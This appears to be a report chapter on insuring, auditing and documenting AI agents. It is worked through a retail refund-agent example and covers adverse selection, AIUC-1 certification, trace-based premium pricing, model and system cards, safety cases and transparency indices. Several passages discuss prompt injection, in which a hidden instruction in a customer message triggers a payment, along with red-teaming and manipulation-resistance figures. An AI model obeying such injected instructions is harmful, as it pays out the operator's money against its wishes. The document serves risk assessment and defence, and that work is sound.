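Suppose one retailer has the agent just described, with an expected loss of $20,000 a year, and another has an agent that wrongly pays one request in 300, with an expected loss of $200,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge each about $110,000, the average, before adding its own costs. The safer retailer would pay at most $40,000, so it drops out, and the price for the riskier one rises to $200,000. Because of this effect, called adverse selection, the safer retailer goes uninsured even though it would have paid twice its expected loss.

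A $10,000 audit that tells the two agents apart restores the cover. The safer retailer pays $20,000 for insurance and $10,000 for the audit, a total of $30,000, which is $10,000 below its limit. The riskier retailer still pays $200,000 and has no reason to volunteer for an audit, so the insurer can treat a refusal as a sign of higher risk.

The audit has to be cheap as well as accurate. The safer retailer will pay up to $20,000 more than its expected loss, and that $20,000 must cover both the audit and the insurer's costs, so a $25,000 audit would be too expensive however accurate it was.

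An auditor could need only $10,000 to tell these two agents apart. With a complete log, the auditor might check 2,000 randomly chosen decisions at $5 each and pass any agent with no more than two wrongful payments among them. The safer agent would pass about 97% of the time and the riskier one about 4%. Spending the same money on reading policies and interviewing managers would probably distinguish them less reliably.

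Similar-looking AI systems may differ greatly. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were similar in ability and age, but the results varied dramatically, apparently because their safeguards differed. Insurers may not be looking hard enough for such differences. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different companies, so the gap between them is weak evidence at best.

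Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. After buying cover, the retailer might raise the agent's refund limit to please customers, or stop paying a clerk to review large refunds. An audit before the policy starts cannot prevent this. Insurers usually use a deductible to leave part of each loss with the client, and they can make cover conditional on keeping certain safeguards. That condition has little effect unless the insurer can check later whether the client kept the safeguards, which is the main argument for repeated tests.

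### Exclusions and AI policies in 2026

Most cover for AI losses is still unintended. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that never mention AI, such as those for cyberattacks or professional errors. Insurers call this silent cover. They have not priced the risk, and the client cannot be sure that they will pay.

Insurers have responded by writing exclusions, clauses that remove a type of loss from cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard policy wording for US insurers and is unrelated to the international standards body with the same initials. Its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and insurers can add them to a commercial general liability policy, the standard business policy for injury or damage to other people. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia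 Insurance have filed their own versions. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

ISO's definition covers any machine-learning system that can create content, including text, images and code. It therefore treats a tool that drafts product descriptions the same as an agent that pays out money, though the risks are very different. Some insurers go further, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists "absolute" AI exclusions that apply across several types of policy.

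The ISO exclusion might not matter much for the refund agent's most common loss, because a general liability policy doesn't normally repay money that the retailer paid out by mistake. The exclusion would matter more if the agent defamed a customer in a message. A retailer therefore needs to check that it has cover for both its own losses and claims by others.

A small market sells policies written specifically for AI, either as additions to existing policies or on their own. By Leung and colleagues' reading of public materials, the sellers have specialised:

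- Munich Re has insured since 2018 against model drift, where a model gets worse as real data move away from its training data.
- Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market emphasise hallucinations (false statements that a model invents) and broader AI liability.
- Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC focus on intellectual property and on errors by technology companies.
- Apollo ibott covers liability for autonomous systems.
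- Coalition covers deepfakes and the response to AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently classified each combination as covered, silent, excluded or not addressed. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public description named it, even when they had not seen the contract. The study is therefore a good guide to what insurers advertise, but it probably overstates what they would pay for, as Leung and colleagues acknowledge.

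These specialist policies cover up to about $50 million, which Trout and colleagues estimate is one or two orders of magnitude less than the largest deployments will need. Insurers also control accumulation risk by excluding large failures at the companies that supply the models. This is sensible for the insurer, but it can remove the cover the retailer needs most. The retailer could pay for scattered mistakes itself, since they cost $20,000 a year. It would need insurance for a runaway day costing $830,000, but such a policy might not pay if the fault came from the model's developer.

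Even deciding whether the exclusion applies could be hard, because a claims adjuster would have to establish whether the model or the retailer's instructions caused the failure. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same requests through the bare model, and checking the retailer's instructions and the documents the agent consulted. Without logs, the adjuster would have little evidence besides the retailer's account.

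### The evidence underwriters want

Trout and colleagues give the fullest list of questions for an underwriter. It describes good practice more than current habit, and they quote a complaint that many insurers do not ask about AI at all. The questions cover the system, the people in charge and the controls:

- Does the agent deal with customers, and does it recommend actions or carry them out?
- How open-ended is its task, and does it work with other agents?
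- Who manages AI risk, what do they understand about it, and can they stop the system?
- Who can change the agent, and can they return to an earlier version?
- What filters, spending limits and access rights constrain it?
- What did tests before launch find, and what incidents and near misses have happened since?
- How often do human reviewers overrule it?

Insurers and auditors can ask whether an agent follows the "rule of two", which works well as a quick test. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three powers: to read untrusted material, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important changes. A refund agent that reads messages from strangers, looks up order histories and pays out money has all three, so a hidden instruction in a message could trigger a payment. An underwriter might accept this for small refunds but insist that a person approve larger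 ones.

Answers on a form are weak evidence because clients often answer incorrectly, by accident or on purpose, and their answers go out of date. Trout and colleagues therefore want four kinds of recurring tests. Benchmarks test many systems on the same questions, which makes comparison easy but gives an underwriter little information about a particular business. Performance evaluations measure how often an agent fails at its actual job. Red-teaming measures how badly it fails under attack. Chaos testing deliberately introduces a fault, such as a corrupted message from another agent, to see whether the damage spreads.

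For the refund agent, performance evaluation mostly helps the insurer estimate how often losses will occur, while red-teaming mostly helps it estimate how large they could be. None of the four can show how many of the insurer's other clients use the same model.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is an attempt to turn such questions into a standard. AIUC launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. It is much more specific about agents than the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a company to organise its testing but sets no passing score. Trout and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention hallucinations, whereas AIUC-1 prescribes technical safeguards against them and makes the certificate depend on passing outside tests. AIUC revises its standard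 every quarter.

Accredited external auditors assess the controls, AIUC explains in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. AIUC itself runs the recurring technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The first accredited auditor was Schellman, whose chief executive criticised the White House accord for not defining an auditor's independence. BSI, the British standards and certification company, also offers the controls audit, and Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November.

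An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells AI customer-service agents. Getting certified usually takes four to ten weeks.

AIUC's response to the Board gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The auditor would look for settings that restrict which payment tools the agent can use, limits on the rate or value of transactions, and records of each tool use. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. A tester would then try to make the agent take forbidden actions and access restricted data. The report would record the pass mark, faults, repairs and remaining risk, but the company using the agent would still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

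This would give an insurer much of what it needs to know about severity. A working cap on daily refunds limits the loss from a bad update even if nobody has foreseen the fault. The quarterly tests alone would not limit that loss, since an update made the day after a test could go unexamined for three months. AIUC recommends a fresh assessment whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions change significantly.

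Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include. If the refund platform's certificate covered only its demonstration agent, an insurer would learn little from it about the version the retailer has connected to its bank account. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly what the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results. He also warns that documents alone may be enough to pass some controls on safety and society.

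#### Who checks AIUC?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser cites a critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. The company selling the agent also chooses and pays the auditor, as developers will in Illinois.

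AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money when certified agents cause losses. This differs from a rating agency, which lost nothing directly when a bond it had praised went bad. But the argument holds only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself instead of passing them to other insurers. It also applies only to certified agents that AIUC insures, and only to harms that lead to claims. The reply is therefore fairly convincing on runaway payments but weak on unfair refusals. If the refund agent wrongly refuses customers who write in Spanish, few of them will sue over $40, and AIUC will lose almost nothing.

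AIUC acknowledged to the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance, that certificates should never replace a company's or supervisor's own judgement, and that reliance on a few assurance providers could cause "correlated false confidence". If one flawed test approved a thousand agents, their insurers would face a new kind of accumulation risk.

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification that the two organizations call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). SOC 2 is the AICPA's widely used scheme for reports on a service company's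 general controls, and it does not cover risks particular to agents.

The combination makes sense for a buyer, who needs to know both that the refund platform protects its passwords and that the agent resists manipulation. It may also subject more of the audits to accountants' independence rules. But those rules will not resolve Korman's objection as long as AIUC writes AIUC-1, runs the tests and has an interest in insurance.

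### An insurance system built on shared data

A certificate helps an insurer judge one client. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers also need shared infrastructure, and they propose a system with eight parts: incident data, catastrophe models, standards, contract wording, client selection, pricing, monitoring and claims handling. Each part would support the others. For instance, the standard would require logs, which an adjuster would use to find the cause of a loss. The cause would then go into a database used to improve the standard and the pricing.

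The shared incident database would combine public reports with insurers' private claims and near misses. Each entry would describe the system and its model, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the root cause and any technical evidence. Public databases rarely give costs, and insurers know the costs only of their own clients' incidents.

Insurers compete on private data, so they may have little reason to share it. Trout and colleagues argue that they have less to protect with AI, which changes so quickly that old data lose their value within months. That is plausible, but data that age so fast are also less useful to the pool. They add that US antitrust law already lets insurers pool claims data, and that a hallucination rate is less sensitive than the details of a security breach. Data on near misses are harder to get, because developers have little reason to volunteer embarrassing ones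 and insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

At first, a client would have a thorough audit every year and repeat the technical tests about every quarter. An audit could have two rounds, with time between them to fix faults. A client would keep its terms if it fixed them, and otherwise would face a higher premium or lose its cover. This process is slow and expensive, but insurers should learn from it which controls go with lower losses. Older kinds of insurance offer better evidence on whether insurers' requirements themselves reduce losses.

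Later, cloud companies and model developers would send insurers data directly. The data might show which model version a client uses, whether its content filters are on, how often the agent takes high-impact actions and whether people really review them. This would be cheaper than an audit and harder for the client to fake. But the model's developer would be supplying evidence about failures that might be its own fault.

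Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the premium:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. For the safer refund agent, that is $100 × 1/3,000 × 600,000, or $20,000. The next three adjust it. Suppose the insurer takes off 10% for good safeguards, makes no change for the sector and then adds 20% for accumulation risk. That gives $21,600, and a 10% profit margin raises the premium to $24,000. With a $10,000 audit, the retailer would pay $34,000, still below its limit of $40,000.

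Tests can help estimate the expected loss. Adjustments to the premium are much less certain, because nobody yet has the claims data to show whether a given safeguard deserves a discount of 10% or 40%. Accumulation, the risk that many clients suffer losses at once, is even harder to estimate, because no test of one client can measure it.

### Pricing from records of what an agent did

Xu and colleagues would price insurance by task rather than by product, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank. The price would depend on the customer, the kind of work and the trace, which is a step-by-step record of what the agent did.

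The method has three stages. Software first sorts each step in the trace into a type, such as reading, writing, sending a message, making a payment or deleting. Fixed rules then score the step on five things: whether anyone can undo it, how far the damage could reach, how uncertain the outcome is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The irreversibility score multiplies a weighted sum of the other four, so a step that only reads data scores zero regardless of the other four. Finally, the trace's overall score combines the average step score with the scores of the most dangerous steps.

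In the final stage, this score and the customer's circumstances give a probability of loss and a likely size. The contract then determines how much the insurer should expect to pay:

Expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is how clearly the loss can be attributed to the agent, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. S is the loss, D the deductible and C the limit, and E means the average over possible losses. Suppose a task has a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, with v at 0.8, ρ at 10%, a $10,000 deductible and a limit above $40,000. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $40,000, or $576. The premium is this amount plus a margin and a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

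Insurers use past traces to set the price, and the current trace can trigger a control before the agent does something irreversible. The system would pause a task for review when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review, such as when a $20 check would cut the expected claim by $30.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 25,000 simulated tasks and on 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs, which they matched to customer profiles. They used 10,037 recorded security incidents to check that they had included the main kinds of loss, and 31 public cases to set the dollar amounts.

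In the simulation, a single price per product was wrong by $17,700 per task on average, and the trace-based price by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and then left, which raised the price for those who stayed. This is the two-retailer example on a larger scale. On the real traces, the researchers set prices without one type of customer and then tested them on that type. The average error fell from $4,067 to $271 for coding customers and from $6,080 to $1,890 for financial customers, though there were only 41 financial customers.

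The losses used to calculate these small errors were not real claims. The researchers generated them with their own rules, from much the same information used to set the prices. The $569 therefore mainly measures how well the price reproduces the rules. Experts reviewed 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but not that the dollar amounts are right. Xu and colleagues say their results can help compare pricing methods but cannot be used to set actual rates.

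Another test came closer to checking the score against actual outcomes. On 5,000 coding traces, the score ranked a bad run above a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network reached 68%, but its scores would be harder to explain to a customer who disputed the price. Both results are modest, and a failed coding task is not the same as an insured loss.

The results on control may be more useful. Accurate prices did not reduce the losses, but using the same scores to choose which coding tasks to review cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers gave similar protection but examined 51% of tasks, compared with 19% when the scores were used. These losses are modelled, but the comparison of review effort depends less on the exact dollar amounts.

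To be safe, the simulated insurer needed to charge for rare, very large losses as well as set better prices. A heavy charge for these losses raised the measure of whether premiums covered claims and administration from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

The method works well for an agent with a fixed job and limited permissions, such as the refund agent, but poorly for a general office assistant. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of past tasks an insurer needs grows with the number of features it has to track, and an agent that is allowed to do anything has no natural limit on those features. The retailer would still have to let an insurer see detailed records of its customers' requests, and arranging that may be harder than doing the mathematics.

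### What auditors say they need

In their own accounts, auditors put more weight on rules and publication than insurers do. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithmic audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Based on this research, they recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings, reporting of real-world harm, a role for the people most likely to be harmed, and some form of accreditation for auditors. Many of the people they consulted would get more work if audits became compulsory, so their support for that is weak evidence that it would help. They have less to gain from publishing their findings or being evaluated themselves.

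Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* and compared their needs with around 400 available tools. Many tools helped to set standards or evaluate a system, but practitioners had less support for discovering harms and getting someone to act on the results. An auditor of the refund agent could easily find software to compare approval rates between groups, but that software would not identify customers who gave up before their request was logged.

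Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the United Kingdom. Few if any of these firms hold certification from the national accreditation service. An insurer that accepts any firm's report may only shift its adverse-selection problem from clients to auditors.

The table sets out the needs of each party for the refund agent.

| | Regulator | Insurer | Auditor | Where the needs differ |
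|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Has the retailer kept the law? | Should we cover it, and at what price? | Is a stated claim true? | An agent can pass an audit of a narrow claim and still be unlawful or too risky to insure |
| Harms that count | Those the law covers, even if nobody sues | Losses the policy would pay for | Those within the claim or standard | Wrongful refusals concern a regulator but may cost an insurer nothing |
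| Main figures | Error rates for different groups of customers | Frequency, typical cost and worst case | Errors in a random sample | An average error rate can hide both unfair treatment and clustered losses |
| Period | Mostly past and present conduct | The coming policy year | The dates and versions in the claim | Only the insurer must put a price on future changes to the agent |
| Data beyond this retailer | Incidents across the market | Which clients share a model or cloud provider | Usually none | An audit of one company cannot measure accumulation risk |
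| Access | Records it can legally demand | Whatever the client agrees to share | Complete records and a free choice of samples | An insurer can reward access with a lower price, while an auditor depends on the contract or the law |
| Publication | Enough to show whether companies comply | Shared loss data, with client details kept private | Freedom to report bad findings | Clients and insurers may prefer secrecy where the public needs disclosure |

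## Documentation formats, and what studies of published documents found

Regulators, insurers and auditors usually begin with documents a developer has written about its own system. EU law prescribes some of these, such as the Annex IV file, but most follow voluntary formats. Staufer and colleagues list twelve, and there are more. The formats describe different things, so even a well-written document can lack the facts a particular reader needs.

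### The main formats

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. According to *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021), a model card was meant to be a page or two about one trained model, so that people could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. Researchers still write datasheets for data they release. Model cards are now mainly the description pages on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing open models.

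Developers of closed frontier models mostly publish system cards, which can run to more than a hundred pages and have no agreed structure. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), sections, measures and risk categories differ so much between companies that buyers can hardly compare the cards. Most system cards also leave out the parts around the model, such as login controls, logging and rate limits, so an underwriter of the refund agent would have to ask about those separately.

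An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, as a software bill of materials lists the packages in a program. The two main standards are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, which gained an AI profile in 2024, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, which has covered machine-learning models since 2023.

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and rail. Two newer formats cover tests and audits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report when it tests whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the circumstances of an assessment.

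| Format | Question it answers | Fields | Can software read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | What is in this dataset, and where did it come from? | Motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, maintenance | Not usually; the answers are prose |
| Model card | What is this model for, and how well does it work? | Model details (including version), intended use, relevant groups and conditions, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results by group, ethical considerations, caveats | Partly; Hugging Face cards can open with structured data such as licence and language |
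| System card | What did the developer test before release? | No fixed list; usually abilities, tests for dangerous abilities, attack tests, safeguards and the release decision | No |
| Bill of materials (SPDX AI profile) | What is this system made of? | Supplier, version, file fingerprint, type of model, domain, training information, data preparation, training settings, metrics and thresholds, limitations, explainability, energy use, autonomy, sensitive personal data, safety risk grade, standards met | Yes |
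| Bill of materials (CycloneDX) | What is this system made of? | Components, versions and fingerprints; the model's task, architecture, datasets, inputs and outputs; metrics with confidence intervals; users, uses, limitations, trade-offs, ethics, fairness and environmental effects | Yes |
| Safety case | Why believe that the system is safe enough for this use? | Claim, sub-claims, argument, evidence, rebuttals | Only if its author stores it as structured data |
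| STREAM | How did the developer run this test, and what does the result mean? | Threat and threshold, example question, number and type of questions, grading, model version, active safeguards, prompting methods, scores and uncertainty, human comparison, conclusions and what would overturn them | No; it is a template for people |
| Audit card | Who assessed the system, and under what conditions? | Auditor's identity, scope, methods, access and resources, integrity of the process, review | No; it is a checklist for people |

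Machine-readable documents are most useful to people who monitor many systems. An insurer with bills of materials from 1,000 retailers could quickly find every client whose agent uses a particular model, which would help it estimate accumulation risk. This depends on accurate version names, but a retailer that rents a model has no file to fingerprint and can only copy the name the developer gives it. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 developers they scored did not disclose how they number and retire versions.

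### Reading a claim of 99.5%

Suppose the company behind the refund platform claims that its agent resists manipulation in 99.5% of attempts. An underwriter would need to know at least six things before using that figure:

- How many attempts were there? One successful attack in 200 and 50 in 10,000 both give 99.5%. The true success rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8% in the smaller test, but only about 0.66% in the larger one (the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals).
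- Where did the attempts come from? An agent can block old attacks from a public list more easily than those of a tester who reads its replies and adapts.
- Which version did the tester use, and in what set-up? In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), scores on a truthfulness test fell by between 1 and 38 percentage points, depending on the model, when software split the task into pieces and combined the answers.
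- Were the safeguards on? A test with the message filter on measures the product, but gives little idea of what happens once somebody gets past the filter.
- Who ran the test? A company that tests its own agent can stop when the result looks good.
- Which failures did the tester leave out? Imagine that a tester makes 10,000 attempts, discards 400 as invalid and counts 48 successful attacks among the rest. That gives 99.5%. If the discarded attempts had all succeeded too, the figure would be 95.5%.

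No single format covers the whole list.

| What the reader needs | Formats with a place for it | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | STREAM; a datasheet, if someone writes one for the set of attacks | CycloneDX can hold a confidence interval but has no standard field for the number of attempts |
| Source of attempts | Datasheet, model card | Whether the attacker adapted to the agent's replies |
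| Model version | Model card, both bills of materials, STREAM | Versions of the instructions and tools around the model |
| Safeguards on or off | STREAM; some system cards | How the agent does in the other condition |
| Who ran the test | Audit card; some system cards | Whether the tester could publish a bad result |
| Failures left out | Audit card, in part | Tests that nobody mentioned |

STREAM is the closest fit for documenting the test itself, but its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so the platform company would have to adapt it. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to areas such as cybersecurity would be fairly easy. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a completeness score, which drops when a developer leaves fields empty. The score can show that the number of attempts is missing, but not that the developer left out a bad test.

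Real disclosures about business agents can be much less detailed than this. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze, a platform much like the retailer's, has been through penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, but they found no published method or results.

Even with a complete report, the underwriter would still have to account for customers making repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a customer who makes 200 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

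### A small safety case

A safety case connects the test result to a loss that somebody cares about. The retailer might argue as follows.

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Manipulation of the refund agent costs less than $5,000 a month on average | The three sub-claims together |
| Sub-claim 1 | Customers make no more than 1,000 attempts a month | Reviewers found 300 to 600 a month in three months of logs |
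| Sub-claim 2 | No more than 0.66% of attempts succeed | An outside tester made 10,000 attempts on the current version, and 50 succeeded |
| Sub-claim 3 | No successful attempt gains more than $500 | The payment system, which the agent cannot change, rejects larger refunds |
| Rebuttal | A customer could post a successful message online for others to copy | The tester's attempts did not include mass copying |

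The sub-claims imply an expected loss of at most $3,300 a month (1,000 × 0.0066 × $500). The rebuttal invalidates this calculation, because if 1,000 people copied a message that always worked, the loss would be $500,000.

The retailer could stop automatic payments once ten nearly identical messages have won refunds. One copied message would then cost at most $5,000, but the total could still reach $8,300, which is above the claimed limit. The retailer would have to either raise the claimed limit to $10,000 or stop payments after three messages, which would keep the total at $4,800. Either way, it would need evidence that the alarm detects reworded copies.

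The safety case is more useful to an insurer than the 99.5% figure alone, because the insurer can see which assumption to challenge. But the retailer chooses the claim, the evidence and usually the rebuttals, so a safety case that no critic has read may include only the objections its author could answer.

### What developers publish: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Several research teams have counted what developers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern the inputs to a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers scored each company separately on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. They then showed the companies their scores, and the discussions that followed raised the average by almost ten points.

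| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own search for the other six |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' own search |

Only nine indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, so the averages are a poor measure of change. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but the company sent no report in 2025, so the researchers had to find its disclosures themselves. Meta sent a report, and its score still fell by 29 points.

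The findings on safety tests are more useful to an underwriter. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do, but only four published risk tests at release. Three published results on how well their safeguards worked, and none gave outsiders enough information to repeat those tests.

A low score can also mean that the researchers missed published information. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the same sources as the human team. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company, while the human team found more than the agent on eight. Wan and colleagues combined the findings before scoring, but smaller studies that rely on one search may well count published information as missing.

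The choice of indicators matters even more. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) puts xAI among companies with about 80% compliance, whereas the Index gave it 14 out of 100. Both projects measure "transparency", but they score different documents against different indicators. An insurer that wants to reward disclosure should therefore check for the specific facts it needs and ignore the total score.

None of these scores measures safety. A developer can earn a point in the Index by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company that has it. Publishing alarming test results would earn the same score as publishing reassuring ones, and the researchers do not rerun the tests to check the results. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the same limit in its study of model cards, where yes-or-no questions reliably show whether a topic is present but not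 whether the information is correct.

### Agents and open models

For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were autonomous, available to the public, and either widely used or commercially important. They looked for information on 45 fields for each agent and found none for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Blanks were much more common in the eight safety fields. Among business agents, the category closest to the refund platform, 66% of the safety entries were blank, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had it in one.

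Only four of the 30 agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This is a serious gap, because a card for the underlying model does not cover the tools, memory and permissions that let a wrong answer lead to a wrong payment. Some of these products will have better documents by now. In the first edition of *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had also found plenty of information about abilities and little about safety.

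Model cards for open models are also often incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used software to search 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, as of October 2022, for standard sections. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Among the 100 most popular models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% one on evaluation. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites a larger study of 61,665 cards, 16.8% of which had a section on ethics.

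Liang and colleagues found that few model cards had a section on environmental impact, but about 85% of those sections came from tools that wrote part of the card while training the model. Developers may therefore leave fewer gaps if their software fills in the facts it already has, such as versions and test settings. The software cannot write an honest account of a model's weaknesses, however. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), safety sections often contain only broad warnings that a model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests or failures that the warnings are based on.

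*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked 14 image and video generators. Of those with a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had one with sections on child safety. The other generators may still have safeguards that they don't document.

### System cards compared with standards and promises

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three spring 2025 reports with STREAM's 23 criteria. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Sixteen criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance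 out of the model, or a concrete result that would have changed the conclusion.

These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of a virology test in which each question has one right answer. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, in which a model must pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only the report would have seen no progress in an ability that could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI stated which version it used, and the makers published their recommendation only afterwards. Google's report compared Gemini with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest.

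The three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before it existed. The study is most useful as a list of things to ask for, and it provides little information about reports in late 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

Other studies compare what companies disclose with what they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

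The title of that study overstates what its method can show. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero. In the 2025 Transparency Index, eight of 13 companies disclosed such security measures, partly because the Index had asked them to. Public scoring can therefore lead companies to disclose more, but more disclosure doesn't show that their security improved.

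More recent comparisons found weak or shrinking commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five leading companies with fuller safety frameworks, but found that some lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also concluded that the largest companies had weakened important commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had earlier scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that some companies had retreated from commitments without explanation. It warns that a company with fewer public commitments may still have stronger internal processes. Checking this requires access to the company, and the *International AI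 Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such outside checks as still limited.

### Whether documents change decisions

There is very little experimental evidence that better documents lead readers to better decisions. Liang and colleagues ran one trial on 42 popular Hugging Face models that had no card or a very short one. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote cards of about 600 words for them, and the team compared their downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models.

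Downloads rose by 29% among the 16 models in one batch (95% confidence interval about 11% to 47%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Among the 26 models in the other batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. The Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in that batch, as Liang and colleagues suggest, but the evidence for an effect is weak because one appeared only in the smaller batch.

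Downloads are also the wrong outcome for a regulator or insurer to measure, because a card could attract users by making a model look professional, even if they ignored its warnings. A better trial would have underwriters price cover for the same set of agents, give half the underwriters full documents and the other half short ones, and check which group's prices came closer to later losses. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) is a little closer to such a trial. Its participants understood a model's behavior better when they could explore it through the card, but better understanding does not necessarily lead to good decisions about the model.

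### Why developers withhold details

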